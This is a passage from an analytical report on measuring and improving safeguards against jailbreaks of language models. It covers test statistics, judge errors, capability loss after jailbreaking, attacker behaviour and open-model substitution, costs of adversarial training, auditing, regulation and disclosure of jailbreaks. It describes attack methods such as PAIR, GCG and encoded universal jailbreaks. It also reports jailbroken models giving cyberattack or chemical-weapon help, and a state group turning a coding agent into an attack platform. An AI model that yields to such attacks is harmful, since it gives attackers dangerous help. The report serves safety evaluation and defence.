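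### What a test with no failures can show

Suppose a tester sends 300 independent requests and the model refuses them all. The highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would give no failures 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

The rule of three gives almost the same answer, 3/300 = 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out 1%. At that rate, a million similar trials would produce about 10,000 failures. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

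The judge's errors raise the limit further. If the judge misses 23.6% of harmful replies, as FAR.AI's did, 300 apparent refusals are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.3%. Reusing requests also raises the limit. Ten replies to each of 30 requests make 300 trials, but they give much less information about untried requests than 300 different requests would.

The calculation also depends on later trials being similar to those in the test. Even small changes of wording can matter. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to disguise them, and one rewording raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often randomly generated prompts cause extremely long or repetitive replies, and got substantially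 different probabilities when they changed how they generated the prompts.

Attackers' attempts resemble the test even less. An attacker reads each refusal, drops what failed and tries variations on what came close, so the hundredth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first. Attackers also share what they find. If one discovers a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people each try it once, most attempts may succeed, whereas the 1% limit would allow for at most about ten successes. The limit is valid for requests drawn at random from the tested set, but attackers choose requests because they are atypical.

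### Where proxy tests help

Proxy tests work well for choosing between versions of one model during training. Beyer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers for between 1 and 300 steps and found that all three proxy tests broadly followed the ensemble's success rate. Plain requests ranked the versions most accurately. A developer with 12 checkpoints would need about 1,730 GPU-hours to run the ensemble on all of them. Testing all 12 with plain requests takes one GPU-hour, and running the ensemble on the best three takes another 433. As with any fixed test set, the developer should keep the requests out of training.

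Cheap tests can also help testers decide where to spend an attack budget. A company with hundreds of configurations of a model could use the method of Helm and colleagues to find the ones most likely to be vulnerable and attack those first. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose the attacker, predicting whether a cheap model writing many prompts or an expensive one writing few would find the worst prompt. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice, and 79% of the time when the difference between the two options was largest. A wrong choice wastes some computing but doesn't make an unsafe model look safe, as long as testers still run the strong attack.

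Using a proxy result to certify a release is unsound because no strong attack is run afterwards to check it. A good score may mean that the model is robust, or only that its safeguards recognise plain requests. The risk of confusing the two is greatest for a model with a new kind of defence, since the correlation between proxy and strong attack results comes from older models with other defences. Extrapolated attack results can't certify a release either. Howe and colleagues warn that even a model that withstands the best current attacks may not withstand later ones, which can run for more steps.

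## From test results to real-world risk

To estimate how much harm attacks on a model will do, a developer needs more than an attack success rate. A simple estimate is

expected harm = A × s × u × H.

A is the number of times people try to misuse the model in a year, s is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, u is the share of those that give useful help, and H is the average harm someone does with that help.

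In one invented example, fraudsters make 10,000 attempts, 2% get past the safeguards, half of those are useful, and each useful reply leads to $1,000 of losses. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. In another, people who want a biological weapon make ten attempts, 1% get past the safeguards, 10% of those are useful, and the weapon does $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, which is 1,000 times as much as in the fraud example despite far fewer attempts.

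| Factor | What an attack test shows |
|---|---|
| A, attempts | Nothing directly, though a high cost may put some attackers off |
| s, success | An estimate for the attacks, requests and budget in the test |
| u, usefulness | Usually little, because most judges check whether the model complied, not whether its answer would work |
| H, harm | Nothing |

A developer has to estimate the risk separately for each kind of misuse. Suppose a model writes every insult an attacker asks for and refuses all help with weapons. On a test with equal numbers of insult and weapons requests, the attacker's success rate is 50%. Multiplying that rate by the average harm of insults and weapons would suggest an enormous risk, although the real risk is small.

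### Whether a measured success is real

The success rate itself may be wrong. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, describe errors that come from the choice of requests, the attack's set-up and the judge. (Tim Beyer also led the studies of repeated sampling and of cheap proxy tests.)

Common test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. A tester needs about 385 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 50% and 60%, or somewhat fewer if both models get the same requests. Beyer and colleagues calculate that some key results from one well-funded laboratory would have been inconclusive on public test sets alone.

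A larger sample doesn't help if the test requests are unlike those of real attackers. Most test requests are short, in English and limited to a single message. One popular set also includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. If a developer allows its model to answer those, an answer is not a failure of the safeguards.

Small differences in set-up can matter as much as sample size. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B in six ways that a careful researcher might choose, varying details such as the formatting around the request and the precision of the model's weights. Five gave success rates between 71% and 85%, and the sixth gave 47%. Some widely used attack software also produces strings that a user of a chat service couldn't enter, so its successes may be impossible to reproduce on such a service.

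#### Correcting for the judge

If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies and misses a share m of harmful ones, the true rate is approximately

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (1 − f − m).

FAR.AI found that its judge had a false positive rate of 2.3% and a false negative rate of 23.6%. With those error rates, a measured compliance rate of 40% corresponds to a true rate of 51%, and a measured rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 3.6%. A model that never complied could still have a measured rate of 2.3%. The same judge can therefore make a model that often complies look safer than it is, and one that rarely complies look more dangerous.

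This correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on every model, which it often doesn't. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on almost 5.3 million replies. The success rates from the two judges differed by as much as 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. The models included four versions of Mistral 7B with different training, so a judge's error rate can vary widely even among closely related models.

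Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 replies by hand for every new attack or defence. That is enough to identify a very bad judge, but if the check finds an error rate of 10%, the true rate could be about 6 percentage points higher or lower. Adding more judges can't fully replace the check, since they can all make the same mistakes.

Beyer and colleagues also acknowledge arguments against their own position. Small test sets let researchers try ideas quickly, and 50 requests are enough when an attack succeeds on nearly all of them. Image generation improved rapidly even though researchers criticised its standard measures. These are good reasons to tolerate noisy results in research, where later studies can correct an error, but much weaker reasons to tolerate them when deciding whether to release a model, since that decision may depend on a single test.

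### What a jailbroken model can still do

A model that complies with a harmful request may still give a bad answer. This is hard to measure because grading bomb instructions takes rare expertise, and a tester would also need to know how well the model could have answered without its safeguards. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

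They did this in three ways. They instructed some models to refuse all questions about mathematics or biology, and trained others to refuse them. They also reworded mathematics problems to be about bombs or drugs, which made models refuse because of their existing safety training. They then used eight jailbreaks to get answers and calculated

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy.

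Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered, so a refusal doesn't count as a wrong answer.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. When PAIR got it to answer, its accuracy fell to about 8%, a relative drop of 91%. PAIR's attacker model had instructions to leave the question itself unchanged. Some other methods, such as retraining the model to answer again, reduced its accuracy by almost nothing, so the refusal training had not destroyed its ability to solve the problems.

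Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and its tax, so ranking two attacks by success rate can reverse their order by correct answers. Suppose one attack gets an answer to 90% of these problems but has a tax of 91%, while another gets an answer to only 40% but has no tax. The first produces correct answers to about 8% of the problems and the second to about 38%, but a tester who looked only at success rates would call the first more than twice as dangerous.

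Llama models lost about as much accuracy with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion, and harder mathematics problems didn't consistently increase the loss. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused the reworded problems because of its own safety training, PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time. Accuracy on those problems fell by up to 26% across the attacks tested.

#### Smaller losses on newer models

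If this tax were large for every attack and model, it would give developers a second line of defence. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tax persists in more capable models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to five Claude models and asked harmless multiple-choice questions from five science tests, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

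Jailbreaking reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy by an average of 33.1% (20.4 percentage points) and that of Claude Opus 4.6, with maximum reasoning, by an average of 7.7% (7.1 percentage points). Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

The models' ability to understand the disguised question explains much of the difference. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the question, and weaker models often failed to decode it. The other jailbreaks generally reduced accuracy by less than 10% for every model except Haiku 4.5. An automated attack that usually got past Anthropic's filters reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only about 2%.

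The two studies differ on whether more capable models lose less, possibly in part because they used different attacks. PAIR and TAP caused some of the largest losses in the 2025 study. Zhu and colleagues tested neither of these, only attacks that don't need a second language model. Llama 3.1 405B is also much less capable than Opus 4.6, so the loss may shrink only at capability levels the earlier study couldn't test.

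Multiple-choice tests also understate the damage. Llama 3.1 70B normally answered 79.2% of the biology questions in the earlier study correctly. With four options per question, a model that had lost all its knowledge would still get about 25% right by guessing, a measured loss of only 68%. Mathematics problems without answer options don't have this floor. All of the tests in the 2026 study were multiple-choice, so the true losses were probably somewhat larger than the reported ones.

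Losses may also be larger on long tasks. Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 21.8% on their test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary experiment, they gave a multi-step task to a version of Opus 4.6 that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%.

A small loss of accuracy on each step can greatly reduce how often a model completes a long task. If a task has ten steps that must all be right, and the model normally gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the task about 60% of the time. If a jailbreak reduces its accuracy on each step by 7.7%, to about 88%, it completes the task only 27% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't notice and correct them.

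Neither study used requests for dangerous information, so both assume that drops in answer quality on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Most of the jailbreaks in the 2026 study also don't get past Anthropic's current filters. But the results are strong enough to rule out the assumption that a jailbreak will ruin the answer. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on such a drop in their safety arguments unless they have measured it for the particular model, attack and task.

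### Whether real attackers use these methods

If attackers have easier ways to reach their goals, A may be close to zero for the attacks that researchers study. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made the best-known argument for this view in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Their team included researchers from Meta and the security companies Norton and Robust Intelligence. They argue that attackers, like businesses, compare costs with gains, and that most can get past a machine-learning system by guessing or using old tricks.

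Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that researchers study the wrong target. A spam filter or fraud detector is usually one part of a larger system that outsiders can't see. An attacker may not know that the system uses machine learning, and may see its decision only after a long delay or not at all. Iterative attacks can't improve without quick feedback. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that they reviewed from leading security conferences, 63% focused on images and 80% used standard benchmarks.

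Finding an adversarial input may be a minor expense for an attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without a recognisable signature. If he is right, making the search ten times cheaper would do little to increase the number of attacks.

In slides about the paper, Apruzzese reports that the team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. The team then examined a commercial detector of phishing websites, which had given uncertain results for about 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone, and again found no evidence of adversarial examples.

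A lack of reported attacks on a detector is weak evidence that none have occurred, because a successful attack looks like an ordinary missed detection and may go unreported. Reviewing the samples the detector classified with low confidence would also miss any attack that produced a wrong answer with high confidence.

#### How much access attackers have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box attack. When the team dropped the requirement for access to the model, the share rose to 34.6%.

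The table compares how many queries outsiders could send with the number that 11 black-box attack papers needed.

| Queries | Respondents | Attack papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1% didn't answer. Most of the papers assumed a query budget that almost no real system had. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 100,000 or an unlimited number, so about a quarter of the systems were open to it. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers can do more than is realistic, but that attacks are still possible in practice.

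Network intrusion detection, which looks for signs of hacking in computer traffic, is one of the hardest settings for an attacker. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders don't have the detector's gradients and can't normally query it. They also can't freely change one feature of the traffic, because many features depend on each other. The paper considers the most practical attack to be small changes made without queries or knowledge of the model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that earlier reviews had ignored how modern detectors change over time. If the operator retrains the model, an attack on the old version may stop working.

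#### Why chatbots are different

Public language models lack most of these obstacles. Anyone can send a chatbot a message, and it usually answers or refuses within seconds, so attackers get feedback that they wouldn't get from an intrusion detector. The main exception is an account ban, since the attacker may not know which message caused it. Attackers can also compute gradients if the model is open.

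Attackers can also run the same basic search without gradients. In their study of Gmail's malware detector, Nasr and colleagues suggest that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one at each step, instead of using the gradient to shortlist changes. PAIR and ready-made templates don't need gradients either. The objection that real attackers don't compute gradients therefore applies to GCG but not to most attacks that work on commercial chatbots.

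Ordinary attackers can also copy a universal jailbreak that someone else found through an expensive search. Testers who use only the methods that ordinary attackers use today would not learn about such a jailbreak until it was published. For weaker models, even the search is already cheap. FAR.AI's jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 cost an average of $58 each.

The usual behaviour of attackers also matters less when H is very large. Nearly all fraudsters may prefer simple tricks, but a government or a well-funded terrorist group could pay for months of expert work. In the weapons example above, ten attempts a year were enough to outweigh 10,000 attempts at fraud. Surveys of common practice would almost certainly miss attackers this rare. Evidence about typical attackers is therefore a reasonable guide to the total risk for a spam filter, but not for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

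### What attackers have been doing

Reports of actual misuse mostly describe attackers using AI to hack, defraud or deceive. They give much less information about how the attackers got past the safeguards.

Developers can see some of this misuse in their own records. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a state-sponsored group that connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to other software and turned it into an autonomous attack platform. It also notes that the use of Claude to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6%, and suggests that attackers have moved on to more serious uses.

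Another explanation is that phishers have moved to other models. Writing a convincing email no longer requires a frontier model, and Mishcon de Reya warns that Anthropic can only see misuse of its own models. The most capable attackers may avoid those models. A fall in detected misuse could therefore mean that attackers are launching fewer attacks, hiding them better or using other models.

Security agencies see the results of attacks whichever model the attacker used. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining tools originally made for red-teaming computer networks with either cheap open models or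 access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

Each of these sources of AI lets people avoid a different safeguard. Someone who runs an open model privately avoids the developer's filters and account bans. Someone who buys resold access to a commercial model may still face its refusals and filters, but the developer sees the reseller's account and may not be able to identify the customer. Testing with jailbreaks doesn't measure how well a developer prevents resale.

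According to Martin, the agency found that the tools exploited familiar weaknesses and gave typical attackers no new abilities, but made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Organisations could have prevented nearly all of the attacks with standard security practices. The tools were easy to detect because they made a lot of noise on the networks they attacked, though later tools may be quieter.

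In the formula, this mainly increases A. If AI lets one person attack 100 organisations instead of ten, total harm can rise tenfold even if each attack is no more sophisticated.

It is less certain how much AI has already increased successful attacks. Three weeks before the warning, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were using AI to find and fix far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both reports may be right, since attackers can use AI more without exploiting the newly discovered flaws.

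### When attackers can switch models

An attacker who gets a refusal from one model can try another. Preventing a jailbreak therefore doesn't prevent all the harm that the attacker would have done with it. If attackers try the safeguarded model first and use an alternative when they fail, the harm that jailbreaks add is

added harm = A × s × (u − v) × H,

where v is how often the alternative gives useful help. If v is as high as u, attackers gain nothing from the jailbreak.

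Suppose a frontier model can complete 60% of some set of hacking tasks and an open model can complete 40%. Suppose also that a jailbreak lowers the frontier model's success rate by 7.7%, to about 55%. If the jailbreak works half the time and attackers use the open model when it fails, they complete about 48% of the tasks, only 8 percentage points more than with the open model alone. On harder tasks that the open model can't complete at all, the jailbreak adds about 28 points if the frontier model's success rate before the jailbreak is still 60%.

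In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this gap for cyberattacks by comparing two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. On 70 tasks that tested particular skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In 2025, open models were six to ten months behind.

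The open models did less well on longer attacks. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI considers this evidence weaker because it ran fewer of these long tests.

Open models also cost much less to use. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same kind of comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro at $0.28. An attacker running simple attacks against thousands of targets might therefore choose an open model even if the frontier model never refused.

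Safeguards on the open models barely affected the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused, but its refusals usually didn't last. AISI notes that people who have a model's weights can often remove its refusal training, and that the developer can't withdraw copies that have already been downloaded.

For the most demanding attacks, however, switching to an open model is still a disadvantage. AISI warned that its results didn't show whether open models would match the large advances that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its US counterpart, found that Kimi K3, a newer open model, performed significantly below the latest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and helped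 with offensive cyber requests, which its safeguards didn't block.

A commentary in Lawfare argues that open models are now extremely useful for a range of cyberattacks. That weakens the case for restricting closed models on tasks that open models already do well, but not on tasks that only the best closed models can do. AISI estimates that effective safeguards on a closed model could delay attackers' access to its cyber abilities by about four to seven months, giving defenders time to find and fix weaknesses. The estimate covers only cyberattacks, and the delay could be longer or shorter for biological or other kinds of misuse.

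## What cheaper attacks change in safety testing

Any update to a model can weaken the safeguards that delay misuse, but most testers have the resources to attack only a few versions thoroughly. In the best cases, replacing search steps with repeated sampling already achieves the same success rate with about a hundredth of the compute. If testers could routinely save that much compute, they could attack every version thoroughly, and developers could train models on far more attacks.

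### Testing every version

Developers already rerun cheaper tests when they update a model. OpenAI replays old jailbreaks, and Anthropic reran its standard safety evaluations on Claude Mythos 5.1. The system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) shows mixed results compared with Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

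An update can also fix one weakness and leave others as bad or worse. Timm and colleagues ran the same 500 expert-built attacks on Grok 4.5 and its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Ten were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, which a tester who checked only biology would have missed.

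Cheaper attacks would let developers run iterative attacks on every checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training). At the earlier estimate of 144 GPU-hours per test, testing 50 checkpoints of a small model would take 7,200 GPU-hours, or about $14,400. If attacks were a hundred times cheaper, testing all 50 would cost about $144, half the current cost of one test. Developers could then see which stage of training had weakened a safeguard, as later training did with Tulu 3.

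More tests also mean more false alarms. If each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a decline that isn't real, 50 comparisons will produce an average of 2.5 false alarms. A developer should therefore repeat a failed test with new requests before changing the model.

### Training on the attacks

In adversarial training, a developer searches for inputs that make the current model comply with harmful requests, then adjusts the weights to make refusal more likely on those inputs. The developer repeats this many times, because the updated model has different weak points. Training also has to include harmless requests, or the model may learn to refuse everything.

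When a model is trained on adversarial attacks, searching for the attacks can take nearly all of the compute. An ordinary training step on one example uses about as much compute as three forward passes. By the earlier count, one GCG step uses the compute of 131 forward passes, so a 250-step search uses the compute of 32,750. Training on attacks found this way would need almost 11,000 times as much compute per example as ordinary training.

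Mazeika and colleagues used a pool of test cases, which reduces this multiple because each search continues from earlier results instead of starting again. With five search steps per training step, for example, the multiple falls to about 220. An attack generator as large as the target could write a prompt with roughly the compute of one forward pass, which would add only about a third to the compute of ordinary training.

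Howe and colleagues found that when developers doubled the compute for adversarial training, attackers needed more compute to keep the same success rate, but less than twice as much, on the models studied. That ratio favors an individual attacker, but one round of training increases the compute that every attacker needs. The training also became more effective on larger models, so developers might eventually gain the advantage.

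Adversarial training takes compute and can also make a model less useful. It made Gmail's malware detector less accurate on ordinary files, and it can make a chatbot refuse harmless requests. Scale Labs' FORTRESS leaderboard therefore ranks models by how readily they produce harmful content and also shows how often they refuse harmless requests. The second measure matters because a model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

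Developers can also use attacks to train the filters around a model. Timm and colleagues suggest that their toolkit could generate millions of prompts for developing safeguards.

### Repeating tests from outside

Some outside testers already run large automated tests on released models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* summarises the study of 7,826 harmful requests mentioned earlier. The testers used the HackAgent red-teaming framework to generate hundreds of thousands of attempts.

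Cheaper attacks should let smaller auditors test deployed systems regularly. An auditor who sends 500 attack prompts to a model every month, at 10 cents each including judging, would spend $600 a year. If the success rate is normally 10%, a rise of about 4 percentage points between two months would be too large to put down to chance. The auditor would therefore notice if a filter stopped working, but a gradual weakening would take several months to detect.

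Auditors could also check the figures that developers publish, such as OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests in its tests. They would need the developer's prompts, judge and settings to do this. An auditor who used different prompts and measured 80% wouldn't know whether OpenAI's figure was wrong or the new prompts were harder.

Independent testers also face a legal risk that cheaper computing doesn't reduce. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that trying to get harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies. The legal protections that developers offer security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

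### A plan in three tiers

A tester can use cheap tests to decide where to run expensive ones, and FAR.AI's results give some support for this. Across five domains on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rates of random attacks and expert-built attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively, so random attacks would have shown where the expert should focus.

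Suppose a developer has 100 configurations of a small model, such as ten versions in ten languages. The table uses the earlier estimates for computing and labour and assumes that each prompt in the first tier takes one second.

| Tier | Test | Targets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 plain requests and 500 reused attack prompts | All 100 configurations | 22 GPU-hours, $44 |
| 2 | The six-attack ensemble, on 300 requests | The 15 that look weakest and 5 others chosen at random | 2,880 GPU-hours, $5,760 |
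| 3 | 80 hours of expert attacks on the assembled system | Biological, chemical and severe cyber misuse | $8,000 |

The total is about $13,800. Running the ensemble on all 100 configurations would cost $28,800 and leave nothing for experts.

The second tier includes five randomly chosen configurations to check whether the first tier misses weak ones. If all five resist the ensemble in one round, up to 45% of the configurations that passed the screening could still be weak, at 95% confidence. Six monthly rounds with no failures would provide 30 checks and lower that limit to about 10%, provided that the configurations stayed similar.

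Experts should try to elicit the most severe harms from a model regardless of how it does on cheap tests. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, by August 2026 someone had found one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. A tester who sent experts only to models that failed the cheap tests would have skipped GPT-5.6 Sol.

If iterative attacks became ten times cheaper, the developer could run the ensemble on all 100 configurations for $2,880 and drop the first tier. Experts would then account for almost three-quarters of the cost.

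### Laws and voluntary commitments

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act defines these as large-scale risks that come from the capabilities of such models, for example risks to public health, safety or fundamental rights.

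The article doesn't set a minimum number of attacks, a budget or a success rate. Until there is a harmonised European standard, providers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice. Providers that follow neither a standard nor a code must show the European Commission that they have another adequate method. The Commission refers providers to the code's Safety and Security chapter for more detailed duties, including how to consider a model's use as an agent. Stephenson Harwood's *EU* (2024), a law firm's summary of the rules, explains that only the Commission can enforce them and that, from August 2026, it can impose fines of up to 3% of annual turnover.

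Cheaper attacks could make the duty stricter without a change to the law. Once most developers can afford to run iterative attacks on every release, a provider that only replays a fixed list of prompts will find it harder to argue that its tools reflect the state of the art. However, outsiders may be unable to check how a provider tests, because confidentiality rules cover the information that authorities obtain under the article.

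The United States has relied on a voluntary agreement for external audits. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment
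- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the other three.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim for the board committees to meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

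None of these dated commitments mentions adversarial attacks, so an auditor could read the developer's test records and interview staff without attacking the model. Cheaper attacks would remove one excuse for leaving them out of audits, but the companies and their auditors would still have to agree on how much effort to put into the attacks.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance services, so it would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. But her concern is reasonable, because each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who finds too much may lose the next contract.

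### Proposals for shared standards

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is a list of common jailbreak techniques, with a method for combining them. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found jailbreak of these kinds reliably makes it give practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require this standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models and domains to test more thoroughly.

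The main objection to the standard is that a model can pass it and still be easy for a skilled attacker to break. The standard doesn't yet cover iterative attacks. FAR.AI says that passing doesn't certify a model as secure, but a government buyer could easily treat it as a certificate. FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for many of the developers it ranks, so governments may want a more independent body to maintain any standard they write into law.

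*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers test safeguards on shared benchmarks and report how easily people can bypass them, what the model can do afterwards, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Developers would report this for each major deployment, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. The requirements would become stricter as models gave more help with biology, and vetted scientists could get access with fewer restrictions but more oversight.

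This would be much more informative than one score per model, but also more work. A model offered at three levels of access on four platforms could need 12 assessments. The GovAI report also acknowledges that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model itself and leave out parts of the system such as access controls and monitoring after release. The report outlines a way to combine all of these into "safeguard levels". A combined level could hide a weak safeguard unless developers also published the separate results.

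The industry group MLCommons has proposed a single measure of how much jailbreaks weaken a model:

resilience gap = safety score on ordinary tests − safety score under attack.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* gives results for draft version 0.5. Of 39 text models, 35 received a lower safety grade under attack, and the average score fell by 19.81 percentage points. The average fall was 25.27 points for five models that also accept images. Both scores come from the same judge, which makes them easier to compare.

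The gap alone can be misleading, because a low score on ordinary tests has less room to fall. A model that drops from 50% to 45% has a gap of 5 points, while one that drops from 99% to 85% has a gap of 14 points but is much safer under attack, so buyers need to see both scores. The draft also uses a standard set of attacks, so it doesn't measure how well a model would withstand an adaptive attack.

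### Judging and sorting the results

Once attacks are cheap, testers may find more apparent jailbreaks than people can check. Suppose a tester collects a million replies, of which 1,000 are harmful. A judge with the same error rates as FAR.AI's would flag about 764 of the harmful replies and 23,000 harmless ones. Only 3% of the flagged replies would be harmful, and one person reading every flagged reply at one minute each would need about ten weeks. If attacks became ten times cheaper and the tester ran ten times as many, the reading would take almost two years.

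Better judges would help, but some cases depend on facts that aren't in the reply. Anthropic notes that security professionals routinely break into systems as part of their work, and that their identity and authorisation distinguish them from criminals. A judge that reads only the text can't check either.

Even experts can disagree about a single case, such as the alleged jailbreak in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The consequences can be serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that the US government shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak.

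### Fixing and disclosing jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, argue that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google has said that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Each claim could be true of different jailbreaks. A quick patch may also block harmless requests.

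Outsiders often have no good way to tell developers what they have found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. To report a weapons-related jailbreak, a researcher must join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which may prevent them from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic has a more open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but doesn't pay for those reports. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that gave detailed help with a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply.

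Developers may also have reasons to avoid looking closely at reports. A record of a known weakness could help someone sue them later, and confirming a serious jailbreak could damage their reputation. They also decide for themselves how severe each reported weakness is, often by criteria they don't publish.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish those criteria, accept reports all year and let researchers describe their findings after a fix or a reasonable delay. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive and grade reports, warn every affected developer at once and publish how long the fixes took. Software security has had an organisation of this kind, CERT/CC, since 1988. An AI clearinghouse would need strong security because it would hold working jailbreaks for many models.

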